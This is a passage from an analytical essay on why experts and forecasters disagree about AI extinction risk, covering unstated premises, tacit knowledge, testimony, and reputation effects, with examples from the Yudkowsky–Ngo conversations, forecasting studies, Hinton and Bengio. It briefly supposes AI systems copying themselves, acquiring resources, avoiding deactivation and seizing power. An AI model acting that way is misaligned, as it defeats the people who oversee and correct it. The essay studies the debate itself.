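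This assumption also affects how people interpret other evidence. If independent testers found by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, Xander would raise his estimate by 10 percentage points because dangerous AI would be closer than he had thought. Zoe, who was also concerned, would worry a little less because the testers had been good enough to catch it. Riley thought the finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but leave less time for one, and couldn't say which effect was larger.

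Of the four assumptions, this one changed most visibly during the 2023 study. The three concerned participants who attributed their changes to the reaction to AI lowered their estimates from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. The last of them had thought more carefully about regulation and admitted mostly leaving it out of the original model. This amounted to assuming that regulation wouldn't help much, which affected the estimate even though the participant never stated it.

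### Premises extracted from podcasts

Identifying unstated assumptions in a debate depends heavily on the reader's judgment. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to do it systematically, using 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently summarized what each guest said about AI and broke it down into a conclusion and its supporting premises. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models also supplied premises that the guest hadn't stated but that the argument needed to be coherent, and labeled each premise as a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a moral judgment.

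About 96% of the arguments had at least one unstated premise. More than 90% of the moral premises were unstated, as were about half of the causal ones. For existential risk, Truong and colleagues paired each of 26 optimistic conclusions with each of 43 pessimistic ones and found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. In each pair the models then looked for the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another one. The table compares how often each type of premise was that starting point with how often it would have been if the models had picked premises at random. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

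| Type of premise | Where the disagreement began | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.85% | 27.95% |
| Forecast | 26.68% | 15.11% |
| Factual | 18.84% | 38.13% |
| Definitional | 17.26% | 3.68% |
| Moral | 1.23% | 15.13% |

The moral result is the most convincing, because an argument for concern needs the premise that human extinction would be bad, and hardly anyone on the other side denies it. It is less certain that causal premises are the most common type. In earlier work that Truong and colleagues cite, language models diagnosed written descriptions of conflicts nearly as well as people did, but they attributed too many of the conflicts to beliefs about causes. The labels also overlap. LeCun's premise that designers can control how an AI behaves conflicts with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's premise that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models classed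 this as a factual disagreement, although it could just as well be a causal one. There are also far fewer independent opinions than pairs, because each conclusion appears in dozens of the 1,072 pairs.

Truong and colleagues then sorted the causal disagreements into 63 questions and 12 themes, and saw the same opposition in all of them. Optimists tend to think of AI as something people design, and pessimists as something that emerges from a process nobody fully controls. This overlaps with the fourth assumption, about whether safeguards will work. The first assumption was clearer in a smaller set of arguments about jobs, where about 70% of the causal disagreements concerned whether the history of earlier technologies is a reliable guide. The method could easily miss the other two assumptions, which are rules about who has to prove what and how far to trust a long argument. Such rules are not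 claims about the world, and none of the five labels was meant for them.

### Why some premises are hard to state

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he pointed out that a cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall, along a curve that depends on the angle of the lean and the square of the speed. Most cyclists can't state this rule, and memorizing it wouldn't help a beginner. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that when we recognize a face among thousands, we rely on its features while attending to the face, and can't say which features we used.

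The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in physics laboratories. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied British groups trying to copy a new kind of gas laser developed in Canada. None of them got one to work from written information alone. Those who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Some of what they picked up was knowledge the earlier builders didn't know they had. For example, the length of certain electrical leads turned out to matter, and someone who copied a working laser could get it right without realizing it was important.

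Yudkowsky's trouble in 2021 resembles that of Collins's physicists. He was sure that skill at science and skill at seizing power had a lot in common, couldn't convince Ngo, and suspected that people needed exercises more than explanations. But a physicist whose laser failed could tell that physicists with a working one knew something he didn't. A sense of how minds work can't be tested this way, and a mistaken hunch may feel just like tacit knowledge to the person who has it. Personal contact also helped the forecasters less than the physicists. The 2023 participants held about 35 moderated video calls across the two camps and barely converged, though an hour every two weeks is much less contact than an apprenticeship provides.

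The philosopher Ernest Sosa made a related point about ordinary beliefs in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2010). A belief can rest largely on years of experience that the believer has mostly forgotten. The experience may have been good evidence, and the belief may still be reasonable, but the believer can't lay it all out for someone else. This fits Hanson, whose nine years of computer research had taught him to expect hard problems to stay hard, and McCluskey, who couldn't document his impression of how general in ability AI had become. It may also fit the superforecasters, who had answered many questions on which the undramatic forecast turned out to be right. But someone who keeps a view because of reasons too numerous to list should expect an experienced opponent to have such reasons too.

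In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), Robert Fogelin argued that ordinary argument works only when people share background beliefs and ways of settling questions. In a deep disagreement, such as the one over abortion, the parties differ about those beliefs and methods themselves. They can be well informed, unbiased and careful, and still have no rational way to resolve their dispute.

In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would react if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. Four of the five, Christiano, Ngo, Shah and Soares, had taken part in the 2021 conversations. This was one of the most informative questions in the study for the concerned group, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered it would not have changed their estimates. Disagreement about whether to trust long arguments may also be deep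 in Fogelin's sense, because a long theoretical argument for trusting them would persuade only people who already do. Someone could instead count how often such arguments have been right, but would first have to decide which past arguments were similar enough to include.

On the whole, though, the camps had too much in common for Fogelin's description to fit. The median skeptic would have multiplied his estimate by ten if testers had found the dangerous abilities, so he and his opponents both took at least one test seriously. Even Gus, who doubted that the five researchers' opinions should affect his own, said the effect would depend on why they had changed their minds.

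### When someone did state the premise

In the clearest, though small, case of an exposed premise changing someone's mind, one concerned participant in 2023 lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct once humans appeared. The concerned group had started from this comparison, but looking at it more closely moved one of its members toward the skeptics. It helped that there was a record to check, as there was at Jane Street in 2011, when Yudkowsky gave up a claim about how quickly faster emulations would take over the market because of a study of factories.

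In both cases the rest of the dispute continued. More often, stating a premise only moved the argument to another question. When Shulman explained in 2008 that the leading project in his scenario would keep its methods secret, he and Hanson no longer had to argue about what an emulation costs, but they still disagreed about whether anyone could keep such a secret. Since 2008, identifying an unstated premise has never brought the two camps to agree about the risk.

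Rosenberg and colleagues described the contrast between the two groups' starting points after the eight weeks were over, so their study didn't test how the participants would have responded to it. Hearing about it might not have helped. Truong and colleagues mention an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) in which people became less open to an opponent's arguments after learning that the opponent thought differently from them. Truong and colleagues suspect that learning this made people see the opponent as a member of another group.

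## Why understanding may not pass from one person to another by testimony

Some philosophers hold that one person can pass knowledge to another just by telling them something, but can't pass on understanding that way. If they are right, Yudkowsky's failure to explain to Ngo what skill at science has in common with skill at seizing power was an example of a general difficulty. Two people could argue honestly for months without either gaining the understanding that had convinced the other.

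### Knowledge, understanding and being told

Hardly anyone disputes that testimony can pass on knowledge. A history teacher, for example, can pass on the year Columbus reached America in one sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that much of what we know about history, science and one another comes from other people's word. *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (Malfatti, 2019) states the usual principle that a hearer comes to know something if the speaker knows it and says it, she believes it because he said it, she has no evidence against it, and she has good reason to trust him or at least no reason to distrust him.

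A hearer may do very little herself to gain knowledge from testimony. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, Jenny gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the way and tells her. Jenny now knows it too, although the passer-by deserves most of the credit.

Linda Zagzebski argued in *On Epistemology* (2008) that understanding doesn't spread by testimony. A good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce it and hope the student acquires it too. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills listed six abilities the student has to acquire. She thought that someone who understands why a thing happened has the explanation under their control. They can follow someone else's explanation and give it in their own words. They can also work out the effect from the cause and the cause from the effect, and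 do both in similar cases.

Duncan Pritchard's example is a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy believes him, and it's true. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he can't say whether the house would have burned with the power off, or whether he should worry about a frayed cord at his grandmother's. The argument for the difference between knowledge and understanding can be put in four steps:

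1. Understanding why something is so consists in being able to follow the explanation, give it and extend it to new cases.
2. Testimony works by getting a hearer to believe what a speaker says.
3. Nobody gains an ability just by believing what someone says.
4. So nobody comes to understand why something is so by testimony alone.

The boy is not an ideal example because, as Malfatti (2019) suggests in *On Understanding and Testimony*, he may not know what "faulty wiring" means, in which case he has learned little more than a phrase. An example from the classicist Myles Burnyeat avoids this problem. A schoolboy can know that certain lines prove a theorem because his teacher said so, and know what every line means, yet still not see how they prove it. Burnyeat thought the schoolboy could only come to see this for himself.

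### Replies from the other side

Kenneth Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, agrees that nobody can grasp a connection for someone else. But nobody can form a belief for someone else either, and we still learn things by hearing them. He thinks some explanations are so easy that anyone who takes in the words has already understood. His example is the early video game Pong, for which "move the paddle to hit the square" is enough. Other explanations are easy only for people with the right background. A boxer who has spent years fighting right-handers may need only to hear that a left-hander is the same, except that you counter the left instead of the right, because this fits with connections she already grasps. A beginner who heard the same sentence would still have to work out most of those connections.

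*Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) argues that listeners have to assemble both knowledge and understanding from what they are told. On the standard view, testimony delivers knowledge whole, like a finished corkscrew, but delivers understanding like a box of parts, which hardly counts as giving someone a corkscrew. Grimm replies that someone who hears that "phonemes can take variant allophones" learns nothing from it without knowing some linguistics. He adds that understanding can take very little assembly. When he heard over the intercom at Paddington Station in London that his train was late because a passenger was ill, he and the rest of the crowd understood why they were waiting.

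An obvious objection is that Grimm didn't understand much about the delay from being told that a passenger was ill. He replies that someone who gives you a mild case of flu has still given you the flu. This refutes the claim that testimony can never convey any understanding, but it helps less with disputes about AI, where people want an explanation they can use to judge what to expect from machines nobody has built. Grimm couldn't work out how long the delay would last from knowing that a passenger was ill.

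Hazlett (2024), in *Understanding and Testimony*, disputes the first two steps of the argument. He thinks the abilities are effects of understanding rather than what it consists of, so you can explain climate change because you understand it. If so, a speaker who can't pass on the abilities might still be able to pass on the understanding that produces them. This matters to a theory of understanding, but it changes little for anyone trying to find out whether a debate has worked, because on either view a hearer who lacks the abilities probably hasn't understood.

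Hazlett also thinks his opponents have too simple a picture of testimony, in which one person states a fact and the other believes it. People also explain things through comparisons, stories and questions. Alfred Hitchcock is said to have explained suspense by contrasting a bomb under a table that goes off, which merely surprises the audience, with one that doesn't, which creates suspense. A listener can understand the point and still be relying on Hitchcock's authority about films.

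### Learning a skill from instructions

Much of the case against testimony relies on comparing understanding to physical skills. Hills remarked that hardly anyone learns to swim or ride a bicycle from a textbook. Malfatti gives the example of a penalty kick. You can listen to all the advice and trust the coach completely, but you won't learn to score while sitting on the bench.

People can learn some skills from instructions alone. Hazlett describes the chef Jacques Pépin's test for how well done meat is. If you touch your thumb lightly to your index finger and press the muscle below the thumb, it feels as firm as rare meat. Adding the middle finger gives the firmness of medium rare, then the ring finger gives medium and the little finger well done. Anyone who has read this can test a steak without practice.

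Adam Carter and Ted Poston answer cases like this by saying that an experienced fisherman who learns a new knot from a friend's description is only applying a skill he already had. Grimm doubts that this answer covers every case. Someone who has never mixed a drink can make a decent Tom Collins by following a recipe. The only skill he seems to have needed beforehand is following directions, and it would be odd to say he had known how to make the drink all along.

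The difference between mixing a cocktail and taking a penalty kick seems to be how much of the task instructions can cover. A recipe covers nearly everything a beginner has to do, while a coach's advice leaves out most of the timing and balance, which the player learns by kicking. This suggests that someone can pass on an insight into AI by explaining it if they can write something like a recipe for applying it. Yudkowsky had no such recipe to offer Ngo in 2021.

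### How much is left for the hearer to do

Three claims about testimony are easy to confuse. The first is that testimony never gives anyone understanding, however well prepared the hearer is. The second, which is roughly Boyd and Grimm's view, is that it gives understanding only to prepared hearers. The third is that testimony supplies material that the hearer must then work through to reach understanding, as a student does after a lecture.

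Even if testimony is never enough to give someone understanding, that can't be the whole reason explanation failed between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Zagzebski accepted that good teachers help people understand, and every day students come to see how proofs work by having them explained in class.

If testimony works for prepared listeners, specialists should have understood one another quickly, and to some extent they did. Christiano followed the cheetah analogy step by step, and Shah restated the argument about planning in words that Yudkowsky did not correct. Both still disagreed with him. Either they had understood those arguments and weighed them differently, or they lacked some preparation that years of full-time work on alignment had not given them. Yudkowsky could believe they lacked preparation, but then he should explain what that preparation is.

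If hearers have to build understanding for themselves from what they are told, it should come after a delay, and a survey taken on the last day of a debate would miss it. Hanson restated Yudkowsky's case much more closely in 2011 than in 2008, which fits this prediction, although Yudkowsky may also have explained himself better in person. In "Education and the Transmission of Understanding", a chapter of his book *The Transmission of Knowledge* (2020), John Greco argues that understanding can pass through the extended testimony of ordinary schooling. Even the 2023 participants spent far less time on their subject than a student spends on a degree.

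Malfatti's account helps explain why more hours of debate may not be enough. She describes a person's beliefs as a web, and says that the person understands a fact when it fits into that web. A fact can fail to fit because nothing else in the web would have led the person to expect it, because it contradicts something there, or because it isn't connected to the rest. As an example of the last problem, suppose an angel tells Isaac Newton in a dream that gravity is an effect of curved space-time. Newton trusts the angel completely, but he has no concept of space-time, so he can't connect the claim to his other beliefs.

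A contradiction is harder, because the hearer has to give up a belief. Malfatti imagines learning that a cheerful friend is in the hospital because she tried to kill herself. This explains why she is there but is itself puzzling, since you thought she was happy. You need to learn something more, perhaps that she had been taking antidepressants, before you can see which of your beliefs was wrong. Many of the skeptics of 2023 may have been in a similar position. To someone who believes that the world changes slowly, a clear account of how an AI might take over could be a second thing that doesn't make sense. The speaker would have to address the belief about slow change, which he might not know the hearer holds, because more detail about the takeover wouldn't help.

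### Why the debaters could not take each other's word

People arguing about AI mostly couldn't take someone's word the way Jenny could take the passer-by's. Each of them knew of well-informed people who held the opposite view, which is a reason not to rely on any one person's word. They had also come to the debate to assess reasons. Hazlett lists three signs that someone believes something on a speaker's authority: the believer would drop the belief if she found out that the speaker wasn't credible, she can refer anyone who asks for evidence to the speaker, and she can blame the speaker if the belief is false. A debater who answered a request for evidence with "ask Yudkowsky" would no longer be taking part in the debate.

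Scott Alexander partly deferred to the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. If they are right, he moved closer to the truth. But he thought their arguments were weak, so he gained nothing he could apply to a question they hadn't answered.

A speaker whose hearer won't defer to him has to give arguments she can check for herself. If he can't put some of his reasons into words, he can only assure her that he has them, and she has already decided not to accept the conclusion on his word. Ngo and Yudkowsky reached this point in their first session. Ngo could repeat Yudkowsky's claim that proving theorems and manipulating people draw on the same ways of thinking, but he had no way to work out how far skill at one would carry over to the other in a given machine.

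Superforecasters may have the same problem in the other direction. They can easily state their rule, which is to find out how often this kind of thing has happened, start from that figure, and adjust it cautiously. But they have to judge case by case which past events are of the same kind and how much caution is right, drawing on their experience with hundreds of questions. A superforecaster who finds a story about AI too dramatic may not be able to say much more than that. An AI researcher who hears only the rule is in the position of the player on the bench. Both sides may therefore have failed to convey an insight in the standstill of 2022, although the tournament offers no direct evidence of this.

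### Testing whether someone can extend an argument

Participants in 2023 showed that they could list the other side's best arguments, but this takes only the first two abilities Hills describes, following an explanation and restating it. The others are harder, especially the two that involve new cases. For example, a student can summarize a chapter on electrical fires well and still not know which of two unfamiliar appliances to unplug.

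A test could separate the two. Before a debate, people in the concerned camp write forty short descriptions of AI systems, covering how each was trained, what it can do and what someone asks it to do. They record whether their view implies that each system would be dangerous, and why, and keep only the cases on which nearly all of them agree. Their view should imply safety in about half the cases, so that always answering "dangerous" gets only half of them right. After the debate, the skeptics say what the concerned view implies about each case. Other members of the concerned camp who haven't seen the answers also take the test, as do outsiders who have read only a one-page summary.

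Suppose fresh members of the camp match the recorded answers 85% of the time and summary readers match them 60% of the time. A skeptic who scores 62% has learned little beyond the summary. A skeptic who scores 83% and gives reasons the camp accepts can use the explanation about as well as the camp's own members can. If the fresh members score only 60%, the camp has no shared explanation to pass on.

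In 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI with the general intelligence of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but that he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Cases like these could test whether a hearer understands the reasoning, because someone who had only memorized the conclusion that general problem-solving is dangerous would probably get the first one wrong. An actual test would need new examples, because anyone can look these up.

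The concerned camp should take a similar test on the superforecasters' judgment. Its members could be given questions about coups, vaccines or elections and predict which base rate superforecasters would choose and how far superforecasters would move from it. The outcomes will eventually be known, so the organizers could also check whether people who had learned the method became more accurate.

A skeptic could do well on a test of the concerned view without accepting it. Malfatti imagines Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that humans are warming the planet. Lilith reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, understands the theory and explains it correctly to her students. She would pass a test on it, just as an astronomy student could pass a test on Ptolemy's false theory of planetary motion. A high score shows that the hearer has grasped the explanation,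 but the explanation could still be false.

### When insight and error look the same

To everyone else, a person with an insight he can't explain looks like a person who has made a mistake he can't see. Both are confident, and both may think their critics are slow and say that the point becomes obvious after the right sort of experience. An astrologer with thirty years of practice could sincerely say the same. If philosophers are right that understanding is hard to pass on, he could also use that difficulty to excuse never having convinced anyone.

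Understanding something and mistakenly thinking you understand it can feel the same. Hazlett describes a driver whose car strains and lurches until she realizes, with a sudden "a-ha", that the parking brake is on. He thinks this feeling results from understanding. But she could have felt the same way if she had blamed the brake when the fault was in the engine. According to Boyd, Zagzebski doesn't even require understanding to be true. Malfatti's web of beliefs raises a similar worry, since a new idea might fit well into a web that is mostly wrong. She expects the criticism that her model is too subjective and proposes to strengthen it in response.

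Failure to explain an insight can be evidence that the insight isn't real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people with a real insight into a hard subject can't explain it, compared with 80% of people who only think they have one. The failure then has a Bayes factor of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, for the insight. A listener who thought the insight was 50% likely to be real should lower that to about 33%. If the two groups fail equally often, she shouldn't change her estimate. The failure would count in the speaker's favor only if real insights were harder to explain than mistaken ones. Nobody has measured whether they are, but it may be true in some subjects, because shallow ideas often come with ready explanations.

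The best reply is to judge the insight by what the person who has it can do with it. Ana, who was about to hire a builder, can ask what happened with the other builders her neighbor disliked, without needing to know what he noticed about the way this one talked. If eight of the ten he warned people about went far over their estimates, and only three in ten builders usually do, she should listen to him even though he can't explain his judgment. Likewise, the driver in Hazlett's example can release the brake and see whether the car picks up speed.

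This reply supports some claims to insight and not others. Superforecasters have a record that anyone can check, but only on questions that resolve within a few years. Yudkowsky's record, which includes some misses he has admitted, is harder to score. Neither record covers what an AI far more capable than people would do. Building one would be the equivalent of releasing the brake, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody would get a second try.

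A teacher could still provide weaker evidence. He could train several students separately, using exercises, and see whether they gave the same answers to new cases. If they did, that would show he had a skill others could learn. But students of Ptolemy's mistaken astronomy would also have agreed with one another, so the answers would have to include predictions about systems that someone could soon build and test, and on which untrained people disagreed. The same standard applies to a skeptic who can't say why stories of catastrophe seem wrong to him. He may be right, but if he expects nothing in the next few years that his opponents don't also expect, they have very little reason to share his view.

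## Public commitment and reputation

Suppose Ana's neighbor has told the whole street that the builder is a bad choice. A month later he sees a roof the builder has just finished, and it looks good. He may decide he was wrong but keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. Or he may climb a ladder to look for cracked tiles, which he would never do if he hadn't criticized the builder, and come down as sure as before. Concern for his reputation keeps him from admitting he changed his mind in the first case and from changing it at all in the second, but the other neighbors can't tell which happened.

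Either could have happened to the people who argued about AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky had been publishing their views for years before they debated in 2008, and many later participants worked for organizations with a known position.

### Writing an answer down

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard reported an experiment with 101 psychology students in New York. Each student looked at a line and picked which of three others had the same length. The task was easy, but on 12 of every 18 trials everyone else gave the same wrong answer. In one version, the others were actors sitting in the same room. In another, the student sat behind a partition and saw lights on a panel that supposedly showed the others' answers but that the researchers controlled. Each student completed two series of 18 trials, and so had 24 chances to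 copy the group's wrong answer.

Some students wrote down their own answer before they saw anyone else's. The table shows how many times, on average, students then made the group's mistake.

| How students recorded their first answer | Behind a partition | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| They didn't | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| On a pad they erased after each trial | 3.90 | Not tested |
| On unsigned paper they later threw away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
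| On signed paper they handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing on the erasable pad cut the errors by about a third, and writing on paper cut them by more than three-quarters. Signing the paper made no further difference behind the partition. Face to face, students who signed gave in slightly more often than those who didn't. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students treated even the unsigned sheet as public because someone could have seen what was on it. Most conditions had only 11 to 13 students, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

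The students who stuck to their written answers were right, and the group was wrong. Commitment can protect a good judgment from social pressure as easily as a bad one from criticism. The students learned nothing new about the lines, only what other people claimed to see. A forecaster who keeps an estimate of 0.1% or 25% after hearing that others disagree may be just as sensible.

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational influence, which is taking what other people say as evidence about the world, from normative influence, which is going along with what they expect. When the researchers offered theater tickets to the most accurate groups, the average number of errors by students seated behind a partition rose from 5.92 to 12.47, even though every error hurt the group's chances of winning. Seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.

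Both influences could have affected the AI debates. Rosenberg and colleagues found in 2023 that one of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds. They thought the peers' influence was more likely to be informational, since people whose reasoning you trust presumably change their minds because they have learned something. But they could not rule out that participants would simply follow their friends.

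### Having to justify a position

Philip Tetlock, who later helped organize the 2022 tournament, spent part of the 1980s studying what happens when people expect to defend their views. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people to write down their thoughts on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with a stranger, whose politics they may or may not have known. Half the participants wrote their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and half did so afterward.

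The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing only one side and 3 meant recognizing at least two. Expecting to face a stranger of unknown views raised the average from 1.56 to 2.05 among people who wrote before taking a position, but lowered it from 1.64 to 1.39 among those who had already taken one. The confidential group wrote equally complex thoughts before and after taking a position, so people narrowed their thinking when they had taken a position and also expected to answer for it.

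Knowing the audience's politics had a different effect. People who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position shifted their stated opinions toward a liberal or conservative listener, but those who had already taken a position barely shifted. This suggests that public debate may lead people to agree too readily with the audience if they haven't yet taken a position, and to stop looking for weaknesses in their position once they have.

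In an interview carried by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock called the open-minded response "preemptive self-criticism", because people try to anticipate reasonable objections. He called the defensive response "post-decisional bolstering", in which "you really hunker down and raise the defenses." *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when each occurs. Having to justify yourself helps most if you learn about it before forming an opinion, don't know what the audience thinks, and expect it to be well informed and to care about accuracy.

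The AI debates met few of these conditions. Hanson and Yudkowsky each knew which side the other was on. Recording a number before the discussion may have made the 2022 forecasters less willing to change it, as it did with Deutsch and Gerard's students. In 2023 the organizers chose people because of their positions and put them into two opposing groups.

It is unclear how far the 1989 results apply here. The researchers measured how people thought during five minutes per issue, and did not test whether participants would accept a good argument against their position. Two months of discussion might weaken a defensive reaction, or give people more time to develop one.

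### How resisting evidence can pay

People may also have a good strategic reason to resist evidence. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project. Each period he gets new but imperfect information about how profitable the project is, and more able managers get more accurate information. Employers see only how much he invests, so they judge his ability by how much he changes that amount.

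Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Everyone starts with the same forecast of the project's profit, and such forecasts are typically off by $10 million. Each year an able manager gets information that is typically off by $5 million, and a mediocre manager gets information that is typically off by $10 million. If both follow Bayes' rule honestly, the typical change in a manager's estimate is

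√(variance before the information − variance after it)

where the variance is the square of the typical error. For the able manager, the variance falls from 100 to 20 in the first year and to 11.1 in the second. For the mediocre manager, it falls from 100 to 50 and then to 33.3. Their estimates therefore typically change by these amounts:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Able manager | $8.9 million | $3.0 million |
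| Mediocre manager | $7.1 million | $4.1 million |

In the first year, moving far from the common forecast is a sign of ability, because someone with good information has reason to do it. A manager who wants to look able therefore exaggerates. Abandoning the common forecast doesn't hurt his reputation, because he didn't make it. In the second year, he would be changing his own forecast, and a big change suggests that his earlier information was poor, so he changes it less than the evidence warrants.

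The manager in this model interprets the new information correctly and knows that he is investing the wrong amount. Applied to a debate, the model describes someone who hears a reason, gives it the proper weight, and keeps repeating roughly the same estimate as before.

Yudkowsky's career roughly fits this pattern. Around 2000 he wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, but within a few years he had concluded that one would probably be deadly unless people first learned how to align it. His later public concessions, to Hanson and Christiano among others, have been much smaller. But the honest managers' estimates also change less in the second year, because they already have more evidence. To show that reputation was holding someone back, we would need to know that he changed his mind less than his evidence justified, and people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about how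 much change the evidence justifies.

Admitting a mistake doesn't always look bad. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, modeled an adviser who reports twice, the second time with better information, before the truth is known. If able advisers' information improves faster than mediocre advisers', and errors have very serious consequences, a change of mind can be a sign of ability. A mediocre adviser is more tempted to repeat his first answer, gambling that it will prove right.

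Li's adviser expects to be found out if he is wrong. Most forecasters of catastrophe by 2100 don't, so their audience can compare their forecasts only with their earlier statements and its own beliefs. Consistency is therefore probably more valuable to them than to Li's adviser. But in a field whose members admire people who change their minds, a well-explained reversal could improve someone's standing.

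### Jobs and funding

A reader who found Yudkowsky's side of the 2021 conversations compelling commented that many people's jobs and funding depended on his arguments being false. If he was right, the reader thought, much of what people called alignment research would no longer seem to address the real problem. The charge was therefore mainly against other people who worried about AI. Shah had acknowledged the same conflict when he said that Yudkowsky's model made Shah's own research look useless.

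Critics can make a similar charge against the concerned camp. Donors fund organizations and careers devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe because they think one is fairly likely. An employee who decided the risk was 0.1% would have trouble explaining why the work deserved the money. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, also paid for the 2023 study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. AI companies have far more money at stake in the belief that their products are safe enough to sell.

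Insecurity might make these pressures worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw in which people were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board. A small research group that depends on one donor could be in a similar position.

But a link between people's jobs and their beliefs doesn't show that the jobs came first. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to look for work preventing it, and someone who doesn't will usually do other work. Neither charge bears on whether the arguments are sound. At most, they give a listener a reason to trust a speaker's unsupported claims less.

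Money doesn't explain much about the skeptics of 2023 either. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters, whose reputation came from accurate forecasts on other subjects and whose community prizes frequent revision. Rosenberg and colleagues report that five skeptics raised their estimates during the project, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error. The skeptics were willing to be seen changing a number, but their changes mostly canceled out, so the median hardly moved.

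Social pressure is harder to dismiss than money as an influence, because it can affect people with no financial stake. Some readers of the 2022 results suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their worldview. A researcher whose friends all put the risk at 20% might find it awkward to tell them 1%, even if no employer would ever find out.

### What anonymity rules out

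Participants in 2022 mostly argued under usernames, and those in 2023 appear in the published report under aliases. Rosenberg and colleagues even changed everyone's spelling to American English so that quotations wouldn't identify people. The two camps still finished far apart in both years. If people had mainly been protecting their public reputations, hiding their names should have allowed them to change their minds.

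The protection was incomplete. The aliases used in 2023 hid participants' identities from the report's readers, but not from the opponents they met on video calls or the organizers, who recorded the calls. In 2022, people could still build a reputation under a username over four months among teammates who saw everything they posted, and the bonuses for persuasive explanations gave participants a reason to defend what they had written.

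Anonymity is therefore good evidence against one version of the explanation, that people privately agreed with their opponents but feared for their careers. A concerned researcher in 2023 could have lowered an estimate from 25% to 2% without readers learning who had done it. Anonymity is weaker evidence against the idea that people were reluctant to back down in front of a few familiar opponents, or to contradict their own earlier words. Deutsch and Gerard's students, for example, stuck to their unsigned answers as much as to their signed ones.

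The anonymous Harvard survey of 2026 came closer to full privacy. None of its ten self-described experts raised their estimates, though many newcomers did. Fear of public embarrassment can't explain that difference, but ten people are too few to rule much out. Someone who has argued for a position for years may be attached to it even in private.

### Two researchers who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, changed their public positions in 2023. Both had expected AI as capable as people to be decades away, and neither had been known for warning that it might cause human extinction.

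Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years off. He gave reasons that anyone could examine. Identical copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, which brains can't do. Large language models also stored far more knowledge than any one person has, with far fewer connections than a human brain. Changing his mind led him to give up his position at Google, but he was 75 and said his age was also part of the reason he left. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work.

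Bengio credited ChatGPT and its successor with changing his mind. In the summer of 2023 he wrote that he had revised his estimate of when AI would reach human level from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He has since said that he came across arguments about the danger years earlier but didn't take them seriously, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. This is one man's account of his own motives, but if his memory is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence that attachment to a career can keep someone from believing there is a danger as well as from saying so.

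Neither man withdrew his warning. In late 2024 Hinton estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years, and a year later he told CNN that he was probably more worried than when he left Google. Bengio chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, whose second edition came out in February 2026, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that LawZero's research had made him much more optimistic. He has now revised his outlook in both directions, though the second revision also reflects well on his own organization.

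These reversals show that a long public record doesn't make change impossible. But both men risked less by changing their minds than most people would. Li mentions research in which people who were confident in their ability seemed less committed to their earlier positions than people who weren't. Hinton and Bengio could also cite new systems as a reason for the change. In Prendergast and Stole's model, the true value of the project stays the same, so a change of course reveals an earlier error. When everyone can see that the technology has just improved dramatically, a researcher can change course without making their earlier view look foolish.

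We can't tell from Hinton and Bengio how often reputation stops people from publicly changing their minds, because anyone it stopped would have gone unnoticed. LeCun shared the Turing Award with them and saw the same AI systems, but he remained a skeptic. He may have been protecting a position he had taken publicly, or he may have found the evidence unconvincing, as the superforecasters did.

### Testing the explanation

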